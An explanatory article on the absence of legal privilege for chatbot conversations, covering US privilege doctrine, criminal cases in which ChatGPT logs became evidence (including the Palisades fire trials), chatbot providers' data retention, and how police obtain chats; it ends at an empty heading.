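# Confessions to chatbots as criminal evidence and the absence of legal privilege

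## What does it mean that a chatbot conversation is not privileged?

A privilege is a legal right to keep a communication out of evidence even when a court would otherwise compel its disclosure. In the United States, privilege covers a client's talks with a lawyer and a patient's talks with a psychotherapist. No general privilege covers what a person types to a chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude that answers messages in ordinary language. People still tell chatbots about crimes. The provider (the company that runs the chatbot and holds the user's account data) normally keeps a chat log of the user's prompts and the chatbot's outputs. Prosecutors have begun to bring these logs to court in cases ranging from vandalised cars in Missouri to murder.

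When a chatbot conversation is not privileged, the user lacks one powerful objection to its use as evidence, since a valid claim of privilege can keep out even a true and decisive statement. The lack of privilege doesn't make the chat log public or guarantee that a jury will see it. Police still need a lawful way to get the log, and a judge still applies the ordinary rules of evidence.

### Privacy promises, confidentiality, privilege and silence

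People use the word "privacy" for four protections that differ greatly in strength. The weakest is a provider's promise to its users, for example that it will not sell their messages or that it deletes them after a month. This promise can bind the company, but it does not bind a court.

Confidentiality is a duty or promise not to pass information on, and by itself it does not defeat a court order. For example, HIPAA, the main federal health privacy statute, restricts what hospitals and most doctors may disclose about a patient. But in *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft*, a federal appeals court read the HIPAA regulation on lawsuits as only a procedure for getting authority to use medical records, and looked to other law for any privilege. California's medical confidentiality law, part of its Civil Code, lists a search warrant among the grounds for disclosure. A California hospital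 that gives police a patient's file under a warrant therefore does not break the law, although a nurse who gossips about the patient may well do so.

A privilege, by contrast, works against the court itself.

The right to silence is a separate protection. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution bars the government from compelling anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. Although lawyers call this the privilege against self-incrimination, it concerns compulsion, and nobody compelled the user to type. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Access to Personal Health Information* (2025) describes how former President Biden's physician, under subpoena from a House committee, recently invoked both kinds of protection, refusing to answer questions by citing the Fifth Amendment and a "physician-patient privilege". The Fifth Amendment would protect the doctor from having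 to incriminate himself, while a physician-patient privilege, if it existed, would protect what his patient had told him.

### Who holds a privilege, and what it is for

Every privilege is an exception. American courts start from the maxim that the public has a right to every man's evidence, and in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trammel v. United States* (1980) the justices wrote that they must construe privileges strictly for that reason. So a chatbot user loses by default, unless he can point to an exception that fits. These are the main ones:

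| Relationship | Who holds the privilege | What it is meant to encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer and client | The client | Frank disclosure, so that the lawyer can advise well |
| Psychotherapist and patient | The patient | Frank disclosure in treatment |
| Clergy and penitent | Usually the penitent; in some states the member of the clergy too | Seeking spiritual counsel without fear of exposure |
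| Spouses, for private conversations | Commonly both spouses | Confidences within a marriage |
| Spouses, for testimony against an accused husband or wife | In federal court, the spouse on the witness stand | Marital harmony |

Who holds the privilege matters because an existing privilege can be waived, or lost, usually when its holder discloses the communication to an outsider. A client who shows a lawyer's letter to a friend has probably waived the privilege, but a lawyer who leaks the same letter without the client's permission generally has not, because the privilege belongs to the client.

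*Trammel* shows how narrow the protection can be. Otis Trammel stood trial for importing heroin. Customs officers in Hawaii had caught his wife, Elizabeth, carrying four ounces of it, and she agreed to testify for the government. The trial judge let her describe what she had seen her husband do and what he had said in front of other people, but excluded what he had told her in private. Her testimony was almost the entire case against him, and he was convicted. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and held that the choice to testify belonged to her alone. The separate privilege for marital confidences kept out his private words but did not cover what she had seen him do.

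Every state has a clergy privilege, according to Middle Tennessee State University. The university also describes a case in which an Oregon district attorney secretly taped an inmate's confession to a priest at a jail. In 1997 a federal appeals court largely upheld the confession's confidentiality, even though it had been recorded.

Chatbot users most often invoke attorney-client privilege. The law professors Roth and Wexler set out its elements in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*. There must be a communication that the client treats as confidential. It must generally be between the client and a lawyer, though in some circumstances an agent can stand in for either. Its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal services, so a chat about other matters with a friend who happens to be a lawyer is not covered. Material prepared for litigation, known as work product, has separate protection.

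### How a federal court recognises a new privilege

The therapist's privilege is a late arrival in federal law. In the early 1970s an advisory committee drafted nine specific privileges for the federal courts, and Congress declined to enact the list. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Privilege in General* (2023 edition), the common law governs instead, as federal judges interpret it "in the light of reason and experience", unless the Constitution, a statute or a Supreme Court rule provides otherwise. That leaves judges free to add privileges case by case. (State courts apply their own state's privileges, which are often statutes.)

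The best-known addition came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen in June 1991 while answering a call about a fight. She said Allen was about to stab another man; members of his family said he was unarmed. The administrator of Allen's estate sued, learned that Redmond had since had about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker, Karen Beyer, and asked for Beyer's notes to use in cross-examining Redmond. The trial judge ordered the two women to disclose the notes, but they refused. The judge then told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond's side, and the jury awarded $545,000.

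The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the sessions and the notes were privileged. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that psychotherapy depends on trust, which the mere possibility of disclosure can undermine, and that successful treatment benefits the public as well as the patient. He thought the courts would lose little evidence, because without a privilege patients would not make damaging admissions to their therapists. He also relied on the fact that all 50 states and the District of Columbia had already enacted some form of the privilege. Stevens rejected the appeals court's approach, under which judges would weigh privacy against the need for evidence in each case, because people must be able to predict before they speak whether the law will protect what they say.

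Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the majority had overlooked the harm the privilege would cause, which he called "occasional injustice". People had always worked out their difficulties with parents, friends and bartenders, he wrote, none of whom has a privilege, and psychotherapy had thrived before it had one. He thought it fair that if the officer wanted the benefits of telling the truth, she should also accept the consequences. He also objected that the majority had asked whether to protect psychotherapy before asking who was providing it, whereas the lawyer's privilege depends on the listener's professional status.

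That last disagreement bears directly on chatbots, which offer the help without the status. Even the majority protected only confidential communications with a *licensed* psychotherapist in the course of diagnosis or treatment, so its holding gives no direct support to someone who uses ChatGPT as a therapist.

Conversations with ordinary doctors have less legal protection than those with lawyers and therapists, although public comparisons, including those of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, tend to group all three together. Federal courts have never recognised a common-law privilege between physician and patient, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The *Jaffee* majority gave part of the reason for treating therapists differently when it said that a doctor can often treat a physical ailment using an examination, some facts from the patient and test results, without the full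 and frank disclosure that therapy needs. Many states have created a doctor-patient privilege by statute, but it may be useless to a criminal defendant. Section 998 of the California Evidence Code (1965) reads, in full, "There is no privilege under this article in a criminal proceeding." If a man tells his California physician how he really got a knife wound, the physician owes him a duty of confidentiality, but he has no physician-patient privilege if the state prosecutes him.

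### Confessions, questions and plans

A confession is a statement in which a person admits to committing a crime, such as "I robbed the bank." Much of what prosecutors take from chat logs is incriminating but falls short of a confession. An incriminating statement is any statement that helps prove guilt, including a question that shows knowledge or intent.

Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* describes a Florida murder case in which, according to an affidavit, a man asked ChatGPT in April 2026 what happens if someone puts a human in a black garbage bag and throws it in a dumpster. He allegedly followed this with "How would they find out". Days later his roommate and another graduate student went missing. Neither question admits anything, and a crime novelist could type both. They are useful to a prosecutor because of when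 the man typed them and what they suggest about his thoughts, but using them this way requires an inference that a plain confession does not. A defence lawyer in an arson case told Levenson that his client's logs were "neither a confession nor a crime scene".

A statement of future intent, such as "I am going to rob the bank", admits no past crime, but it can help prove a plan if the robbery happens, and it may prompt someone to try to prevent the robbery. Existing privileges are weakest for such statements. Attorney-client privilege has an exception for exchanges that enable a crime or fraud. The *Jaffee* majority expected the therapist's privilege to give way where only the therapist's disclosure could avert a serious threat of harm. An older edition of the California Code removes the doctor's privilege where someone sought the doctor's services to plan a crime or to escape detection after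 one.

A suspect who asked a chatbot for help hiding a body would not necessarily have been safe if he had asked a professional instead. Roth and Wexler think existing law protects many conversations with chatbots, but they have no doubt that prosecutors should be able to obtain prompts like those in the Florida case.

### How the words reach a court

A warrant is a judge's order, based on probable cause, that allows police to search or seize. A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony, and it needs less justification than a warrant. Civil discovery is the pretrial process by which each side in a lawsuit can require evidence from the other, and sometimes from outsiders. The Allen family's side used it to ask for Beyer's notes.

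Even a good claim of privilege does not stop police from carrying out a valid warrant. In the cases that Roth and Wexler collect, police seize the files first and the argument over privilege comes afterwards. A judge may appoint a special master, an outsider who sorts the protected documents from the rest, or may require a filtering procedure. Privilege therefore mostly limits what the government may do with the contents of the files once it has them.

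### The lawyer and the diary

Roth and Wexler illustrate the scope of a privilege with an example. A client tells his lawyer, "I robbed the bank." The next night he writes in his diary that he robbed the bank and that he told his lawyer so.

If he spoke to the lawyer in confidence and to get legal help, that conversation is privileged. The diary entry does not waive the privilege, so the prosecution still cannot subpoena the lawyer. But the diary itself is not privileged. If police find it while searching his house under a warrant, they can use the entry, or at least the part that confesses to the robbery. The privilege covers his communication with the lawyer but not the underlying fact, even when he records that fact elsewhere in the same words. A client who has told his lawyer everything therefore gains no protection for repeating it to a chatbot.

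A plain confession to a chatbot is much more like a diary entry than a conversation with a lawyer. No lawyer takes part, and investigators can obtain the written record with a warrant. The user may be worse off than the diarist, because a diary is kept at home while the provider holds a copy of the chat. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York refused to protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, reasoning that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, a legal blog).

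The comparison with a diary is imperfect because a chatbot answers. People consult it to learn things they did not know, so Roth and Wexler place it somewhere between a note-taking program and a human expert. The law already protects some exchanges with people who are not lawyers. A client who brings his own interpreter to the lawyer's office keeps his privilege, and one court protected notes that a client had made in Farsi to help him talk to his attorney. Roth and Wexler argue that a chat could likewise be privileged in its own right if the client needed it to explain his case to his lawyer. Their argument does not cover someone who types "I robbed the bank" to a chatbot with no plan to consult a lawyer.

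## In which criminal cases have chatbot messages been used?

In 2025 Ryan Schaefer, a student in Springfield, Missouri, left an off-campus party drunk and damaged 17 vehicles in a Missouri State University parking lot. He shattered windscreens, dented bonnets and broke mirrors and wipers. About ten minutes after leaving the scene, he opened ChatGPT. According to the police records described in Tech Times UK's *Don't Admit Anything* (2026), he spent an hour admitting the damage, asking about his chances of arrest and wondering whether the police could trace it to him. He also insisted that they had no proof. Around 4:30 a.m. he wrote that he was back at his apartment.

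Police found the conversation because Schaefer handed over his iPhone and its password. The 30-page log included a warning from ChatGPT that messages can become evidence. Schaefer pleaded guilty to felony property damage. A judge sentenced him to five years of probation and 200 hours of community service, banned him from drinking during the probation and set a curfew from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

Messages like these are easy to interpret, but their effect on the case is harder to judge. The police must have had some reason to talk to Schaefer before they read the log, since he gave them the phone. The log would have made it difficult for him to deny the damage at a trial, which may be partly why he pleaded guilty. Because of the plea, prosecutors never had to prove anything to a jury, so we can only guess how much the log contributed.

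### Questions in a Florida murder case

Most messages that prosecutors have publicly quoted are less direct than Schaefer's. Hisham Abugharbieh, a Florida man, allegedly asked ChatGPT about putting a human in a garbage bag, for example. Prosecutors have charged him with two counts of first-degree premeditated murder over the disappearance of Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, University of South Florida graduate students, one of whom was his roommate.

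The affidavit that Levenson describes dates the garbage-bag question to 13 April 2026, before the two students went missing. Abugharbieh also allegedly asked whether he could legally keep a gun at home without a licence, and whether someone could change a car's Vehicle Identification Number. On 19 April, after the students had vanished, he allegedly asked whether anyone had ever survived a sniper's shot to the head, whether water can be hot enough to burn at once, and "Will my neighbors hear my gun". On 23 April he allegedly asked, "What does missing endangered adult mean".

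The question of 13 April matters because officials later said they found Limon's body in a garbage bag. They also found human remains in a second bag, but had not confirmed that they were Bristy's when Levenson wrote.

The later messages are weaker evidence, at least on their own. The students were already missing by 19 April, when he asked whether the neighbours would hear a gun, so the question helps to prove a plan to kill them only if one of them was still alive. It would have looked like planning if he had typed it a week earlier. Any worried roommate might look up "missing endangered adult" after reading the phrase in a police notice.

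The charges against Abugharbieh are allegations that no jury has yet heard. When Levenson's article appeared in spring 2026, he was in custody without bond and had not entered a plea. The public defender's office declined to discuss the details, citing his right to a fair trial. Levenson does not explain how investigators obtained the messages.

### The Palisades fire

The best-known case, and the hardest to interpret, is that of Jonathan Rinderknecht, a 29-year-old former Uber driver. In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with starting the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people in Los Angeles and destroyed about 6,800 structures. They alleged that he lit a brush fire, known as the Lachman fire, on a hillside above the Pacific Palisades neighbourhood just after midnight on 1 January 2025. Firefighters thought they had put it out, but according to prosecutors it smouldered in the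 roots of dense vegetation until strong winds brought it back to the surface on 7 January.

*Criminal Complaint* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, includes an affidavit in which an agent of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) quotes three messages sent to ChatGPT. Rinderknecht admits in them to burning a Bible, but not to setting fire to anything else.

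He wrote the earliest on 11 July 2024, almost six months before the fire. It was a request for a picture, "a dystopian painting" with a burning forest at one side and a crowd running from it. Beyond a huge gate with a dollar sign on it, the richest people would laugh and dance as they watched the world burn. On 1 November he told ChatGPT, "I literally burnt the Bible that I had", and said he had felt liberated. (He had told a relative about burning the Bible in August, so that message at least had some support outside the chat.)

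Rinderknecht sent the third message minutes after the Lachman fire began. At about 12:17 a.m. he got through to 911 and reported the fire. During the call he typed to ChatGPT, "Are you at fault if a fire is lift because of your cigarettes", evidently meaning "lit". ChatGPT answered yes and explained why.

The agent thought this question was a ruse, although on its face it comes close to admitting an accident. Rinderknecht was making a three-minute screen recording on his phone at the time, which captured both the question and his failed attempts to reach 911. The agent concluded that he wanted a record of himself trying to help, and evidence for "a more innocent explanation" of the fire. If that's right, the message is almost the reverse of a confession, because he was suggesting that a cigarette had caused a fire he had started with a lighter. The difference mattered because he was charged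 with starting the fire *maliciously*, and an accident with a cigarette would not have fitted that charge.

The words alone can't settle which reading is correct, so the government needed evidence from outside the chat, and it had a lot. Two videos that Rinderknecht took in a clearing on the hill at 11:47 p.m. show no fire. A camera nearly five miles away first recorded the fire at 12:12:01 a.m., and its footage from 35 seconds earlier showed no fire. Half a minute after the fire appeared on camera, Rinderknecht tried to call 911. Data from his phone carrier put him within about 30 to 40 feet of where investigators believe the fire started, and he was still in the clearing when he made his fourth attempt, more than a minute later. But in an interview on 24 January, he repeatedly told investigators that he had first seen the fire after walking much of the way down the trail.

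He admitted in the same interview that he had carried a lighter up the hill, but said he couldn't remember what kind. Investigators found a green barbecue lighter in his glove compartment, and a laboratory matched DNA on it to his. Records from T-Mobile and AT&T showed no other phone near the clearing, although Verizon's records for that night no longer existed. Investigators ruled out a cigarette as the cause because the fire had grown too quickly and the weather was wrong for a cigarette to have started it.

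Some of the evidence in the affidavit is weaker. For example, the agent reported that an artery in Rinderknecht's neck pulsed visibly whenever he was asked who had started the fire, and took this as a sign of extreme anxiety about the question. But an innocent man might well be anxious too if federal agents suspected him of arson.

The chats were a small part of the evidence. The U.S. Justice Department's press release announcing the arrest, *Florida Man Arrested on Federal Criminal Complaint*, summarises the evidence at some length but does not mention ChatGPT.

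### What two juries made of it

Jurors at the first trial, in June 2026, heard much more from the chats. Investigators had used more than 40 search warrants in the case and retrieved data from Rinderknecht's two phones, although he had refused to give them his passwords. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect’s vision of burning city* describes a transcript in which he asked for images of burning trees and of people screaming and drowning, then cursed at the chatbot when it replied that the scenes broke its content policy. Judge Anne Hwang let prosecutors show the jury his prompts but not the AI-generated pictures. According to TechSpot (2026), prosecutors also used a message in which he asked ChatGPT, "why am I so angry all the time?"

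An ATF agent testified that, shortly after officers served a search warrant, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to delete all video messages from iCloud, according to MCAC's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026), a bulletin from a Maryland government centre. The question suggests he wanted to hide something, but it doesn't show what the videos contained, and people have many reasons for not wanting the police to watch their private videos.

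After hours of testimony about what the angry defendant had told a chatbot, defence lawyer Steve Haney obtained a large concession from Michael Montevidoni, the lead ATF agent. Montevidoni agreed that he had seen no prompt or search on any device about how to plan a fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palisades fire defendant was spiraling mentally when blaze ignited, ATF agent testifies* (2026).

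The jury deadlocked 10–2 in favour of acquittal, and Hwang declared a mistrial. Haney said those ten jurors had "resoundingly found that the government's case was not strong" (Claims Journal, 2026). *Now We Have The Answer* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that some jurors doubted Rinderknecht alone could be held responsible for the devastation of the Palisades fire, and said the government's emphasis on his mental and emotional state had backfired. One juror who favoured acquittal doubted the theory that the fire had smouldered underground for a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*.

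Prosecutors changed the case before retrying it in November. They dropped a third charge, for setting timber on fire, and rewrote one of the two arson counts to cover only the Lachman fire. They spent less time on Rinderknecht's resentment of the rich and more on where he was. According to Hindustan Times' *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire that killed 12* (2026), they still showed the jury the screen recording and the cigarette question, which they presented as parts of an alibi he was trying to build.

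Haney told the second jury that nobody had seen Rinderknecht start a fire. Two neighbours and a firefighter said they had heard a bang from the direction of the hill, which Haney offered as evidence of fireworks. Another neighbour had seen teenagers running from the direction of the trailhead. Haney called the angry text messages "evidence of the man, not evidence of the act." On 20 November 2026 the jury convicted Rinderknecht on both counts. He will be sentenced on 17 March 2027 and faces between 5 and 40 years in prison.

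These two trials are the closest thing available to a test of whether chat logs decide cases. Both juries learned of the cigarette question, but the first leaned heavily towards acquittal and the second convicted, so the question alone can't explain the verdict. If anything, the prosecution did better when it relied less on the anger and resentment that it had used the image prompts to illustrate. The Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson retrial ends with conviction of man* (2026) covers the second trial and the verdict without mentioning ChatGPT.

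This is a rough test because twelve different people heard a narrower case with some new evidence, including laboratory tests in which a lighter ignited litter from the site 91 percent of the time. Haney pointed out that all 67 test fires went out by themselves. Some of the November jurors may also have decided that the cigarette question was a lie and given it real weight. *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, reports that jurors cited Rinderknecht's own testimony as key evidence. The Los Angeles Times and Hindustan Times accounts do not mention this, so the claim needs some caution.

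### Threats, and a case that began with the chats

Darren Zhou's chats influenced his case more, though mainly at the start. Zhou, who lived in Palm Beach County, Florida, repeatedly told ChatGPT about plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, according to a police affidavit cited in TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). OpenAI contacted the FBI, which passed the information to local police. They identified the woman and found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages since their relationship ended.

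Police arrested Zhou in May 2026, and he faced charges of stalking and making electronic threats. In August he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. Police said the ChatGPT conversations supported the credibility of the threats.

Without the chats, the police might never have looked for the woman. But the anonymous messages were the evidence of conduct aimed directly at her, since typing to ChatGPT is not itself stalking. The chats helped to show how seriously to take that conduct. As with Schaefer, the guilty plea makes it impossible to say what a jury would have made of either set of messages.

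At least one case predates all of these. Levenson mentions a 2024 murder trial in Virginia in which a conversation with Snapchat's AI chatbot was key evidence.

The table sets out the four cases in which the messages, or at least their substance, are public.

| Defendant and charge | What he typed | Before or after the act | How investigators got it | Other evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
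| Ryan Schaefer, Missouri: felony property damage | An admission, with questions about arrest and tracing | After, starting within about ten minutes | He handed over his phone and password | The 17 damaged vehicles | Guilty plea; five years' probation and 200 hours' community service |
| Jonathan Rinderknecht, California: federal arson | Image prompts about fire and wealth; a question about fault for a cigarette fire; a question about deleting videos | Image prompts months before; cigarette question minutes after; deletion question after a search warrant | Agents retrieved data from his two phones; more than 40 warrants in the case | Phone location, fire cameras, a lighter, his statements to investigators | Mistrial in June 2026; convicted on both counts in November; sentencing in March 2027 |
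| Hisham Abugharbieh, Florida: two counts of first-degree murder | Alleged questions about a body in a garbage bag, guns and a missing adult | Both before and after the disappearance | Levenson does not explain | A body in a garbage bag; unidentified remains in another | Allegations only; no plea as of spring 2026 |
| Darren Zhou, Florida: stalking and electronic threats | Descriptions of plans to harm an ex-girlfriend | Before any physical harm | OpenAI alerted the FBI | His anonymous messages to her | Guilty plea; eight years' probation |

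### Twelve public cases

In August 2026 the Washington Post published a review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over the previous two years. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) puts the count at "at least" 12 and says it includes civil as well as criminal proceedings.

In one of the civil cases, the messages came from the person suing, who was not accused of anything. A teenager identified in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked the chatbot to explain his father's remark about a million-dollar settlement. He later settled with three of the companies and dropped the claim against Meta. Mike Morgan, a partner at the firm that represented him, said the chats had not affected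 the outcome, though as a lawyer for that side he had an interest in saying so.

Investigators have surely read someone's chats in more than 12 cases. TechSpot notes that much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. OpenAI alone disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and law enforcement in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as in the same period a year earlier. Most of those disclosures may never have led to a public court filing that a journalist could find. Providers' figures also exclude cases in which police read the chats on a suspect's own phone, as they did with Schaefer.

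A count of citations also doesn't measure how much each conversation mattered. A case in which a lawyer quotes one prompt in passing counts the same as one that began with the chat log. No one knows how many investigators searched a suspect's chats and found nothing worth quoting, so the 12 cases can't show how often such searches turn up something useful.

The same gaps make it hard to test the common idea that large numbers of people are confessing crimes to chatbots. Of the four defendants in the table, only Schaefer confessed. Zhou described what he planned to do, and Abugharbieh allegedly asked questions. Rinderknecht described burning a Bible, which was not the crime charged, and asked about an accident that prosecutors say never happened. The public cases therefore don't support the claim that most of these messages are confessions.

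But these four cases may well understate how many people confess. Someone who has typed out a full account of a crime has a strong reason to plead guilty, and after a plea there is no trial at which prosecutors would read the messages aloud. Schaefer's messages became public through police records. Other confessions may be in closed files, while an ambiguous question in a contested case gets two weeks in court and a lot of press coverage. Because the four cases became public for such different reasons, they are a poor sample of what people type.

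### Chat logs and search histories

Legal experts told Levenson that the law treats chat logs much like Google searches, which prosecutors were using well before chatbots. In 2025 a jury convicted Brian Walshe of murdering his wife, Ana, after prosecutors showed it his searches, including "10 ways to dispose of a dead body" and a question about whether prosecutors can bring a murder charge when the victim hasn't been found. Neither search is a confession. Abugharbieh's alleged questions would serve the same purpose at a trial, and he could have typed most of them into Google unchanged.

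Searches, like chatbot prompts, can also be ambiguous. At Karen Read's trials over the death of a Boston police officer found in the snow, lawyers argued about what a witness meant when she searched for how long it takes to die in the cold. Read was ultimately acquitted of the most serious charges. Walshe's conviction and Read's acquittal are a poor guide to the power of search histories in general, because both cases had plenty of other evidence and Read had not typed the disputed search.

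Some people think chat logs reveal much more about what a person was thinking. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert and lawyer, told Levenson that suspects expect their chats to stay confidential and so "ask very straightforward, very direct questions." Experts cited by Racovsky go further, saying that chats reveal thought and intention with unprecedented clarity.

That fits Schaefer well enough, since few people would tell a search engine that they were home eating mozzarella sticks. It fits Rinderknecht badly, though, and investigators had both his searches and his chatbot messages, so the two can be compared directly. According to The Straits Times, his Google history included the phrases "kill all the billionaires" and "fires burning against a wealthy city". Those are blunter than any of the prompts in the complaint. His long exchanges with ChatGPT gave jurors more words to interpret,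 but they still had to decide whether his requests for pictures of burning forests meant that he wanted to burn one. Haney told Levenson that the government was asking the jury "to read a man's mind through a search bar", and his objection would apply to either record.

Chat logs differ from search histories as evidence because the chatbot replies and the user often answers back. When ChatGPT refused Rinderknecht's request because it depicted widespread suffering, he replied, "That's the reality", and after further refusals he swore at it. Jurors also saw that exchange. If he had used a search engine, prosecutors would have had only the original request.

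## How do police obtain a conversation?

When someone sends a message to ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers generate the reply, and OpenAI saves the exchange to the user's account. The phone or laptop mostly just displays it. Police can therefore look for the conversation both on the suspect's device and at the company, and a suspect who gets rid of it in one place may leave it in the other. If Rinderknecht had deleted his cigarette question from his account, for example, the screen recording would still have been on his phone.

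### What the company keeps, and for how long

The main terms for ordinary consumer accounts are these:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | As long as Anthropic reasonably needs them, unless the user deletes them | 18 months by default, which the user can change |
| Temporary or "incognito" chats | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | Up to 72 hours |
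| What can outlast deletion | Any chat, for up to 30 days; longer for security or legal reasons | Any chat, for up to 30 days; flagged chats, for up to two years | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion from its servers within 30 days. Archiving a chat doesn't shorten the time that OpenAI keeps it. Deleting a chat doesn't delete files that the user saved separately, so a photograph could remain after the conversation about it is gone.

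Chatbot companies may keep conversations even when the user chooses a temporary mode. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for safety purposes, although the chat never appears in the user's history. Anthropic keeps incognito conversations with Claude for a month, or longer if a business customer has set a longer period, according to its *Use incognito chats*. These modes hide a conversation from a partner who picks up the user's phone, but police with a warrant can still obtain it from the company if the company has not yet deleted it.

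According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage policy, and may keep the scores from those systems for up to seven years. Requests for help with a crime are more likely to trigger a flag than ordinary requests, so the chats that police most want may be among those that Anthropic keeps longest.

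Google describes its default for Gemini in *Gemini*, a page about the chatbot's privacy settings. Google (2025) said it kept chats for three years if its reviewers had read them, and kept conversations for up to 72 hours even when the user had switched off activity saving. Terms.Law (2026), an automated assessment of companies' terms, still listed both periods in June 2026. Gadget Review's *Google Gemini Gets Smarter (And More Private) With New Chat Features* gives the 72-hour figure for temporary chats. As of May 2026, Google (2026) said human reviewers may look at chats to help protect the public, even when the "Keep Activity" setting is off.

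Google separates reviewed chats from the user's account. If a user agrees, Anthropic keeps chats for training for up to five years, with identifying details removed. Such copies are harder for police to use, since a warrant normally identifies an account. But a confession may well contain names and places that point to its author.

### Orders to keep chats that users have deleted

Police can ask a company to preserve a user's data before they have a warrant, and this can keep the data from being deleted on schedule. OpenAI (2026) agrees in its rules for government requests to preserve the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if police ask for an extension. Police can't read the data at this stage, but a suspect who deletes a chat a week after the request has probably removed it only from his own view.

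A civil lawsuit had a similar effect on a huge number of ChatGPT users in 2025. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have erased. OpenAI confirmed that it was preserving deleted and temporary conversations, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers whose agreements prevent OpenAI from storing their messages.

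OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under that order ended on 26 September 2025. A month later, in an update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI said it was still storing some user data from April to September of that year. A confession deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist. OpenAI said it would not give this data to anyone "at this time" and could use it only to meet legal obligations. Those obligations include obeying search warrants, so police might still be able to obtain the data with one.

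The same litigation forced OpenAI to hand over chats as well as keep them. Data Privacy + Security Insider, a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs first sought 120 million logs and OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search that sample itself and disclose only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, partly because unrelated chats might still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. She thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order protected users enough. District Judge Stein upheld her orders in early January 2026.

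The sample would be of little use to a detective who wants one suspect's chats. Stein's reasoning is more relevant to criminal cases. He gave ChatGPT users' privacy less weight than that of people who were secretly wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given OpenAI their messages. The government makes a similar argument about the Fourth Amendment, and the Supreme Court rejected a version of it less than six months after Stein's decision.

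### Searching the phone

The easiest way for police to get a suspect's chats is to ask him for them. Schaefer gave police his iPhone and its password, so they didn't need a warrant. Consent must be voluntary, but police don't have to tell a suspect that he may refuse. He can limit his consent, for instance to the photographs on his phone.

Without consent, police normally need a warrant to search a phone, even after lawfully arresting its owner. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) restates the reason the Court gave for this rule in *Riley v. California* (2014). Officers making an arrest may search a handbag without a warrant, but a phone holds "vast quantities of personal information." To get the warrant, police must show a judge a fair probability that the phone contains evidence of a crime and describe what they want to search for.

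Police can get data from a phone without its owner's cooperation. Agents did this with Rinderknecht's phones, without his passwords. Police can also find chats when they search a building under a warrant. Agents seized Heppner's exchanges with Claude this way at his home, according to Akin's *Court Finds AI Platform Communications Not Protected by Privilege* (2026).

Chatbots complicate phone searches because the app may load older conversations from the company's servers. An officer scrolling through them could be reading material that was never stored on the phone. A warrant for the device doesn't automatically cover everything in an online account, so a careful investigator asks the judge to authorize searching both.

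### Asking the company

If police have an account's username and only want to know who uses it, a subpoena is usually enough. OpenAI may respond to one by disclosing what it calls non-content data, such as the user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history.

OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent to disclose the content of a conversation, meaning the prompts and replies. Police must unambiguously identify the account and state the kinds of records they want and the period those records should cover. Microsoft makes the same distinction between content and other data. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that xAI is vaguer, asking for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant." The FBI nevertheless used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot, Grok.

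OpenAI promises to tell users about a government demand before it hands over their data, unless the law prohibits notice or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when someone is in danger. If a court has forbidden the company to tell a user, the user finds out only after that order expires, when the police may already have had the chats for months.

In an emergency, police can ask for data without a warrant or subpoena. They must explain to OpenAI what the emergency is, why they don't have time to get legal process, and how the data would help to avert it. OpenAI then decides whether disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. (A company may also contact police without any request, as OpenAI did about Zhou.)

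Police outside the United States may need another government's help. OpenAI Ireland serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so a Dutch detective would normally have to go through the Irish legal system, although it sometimes accepts a foreign order directly. An English detective would deal with OpenAI's American company, which also sometimes accepts foreign orders and otherwise tells police to use a treaty or another agreement between the two governments.

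### The Stored Communications Act

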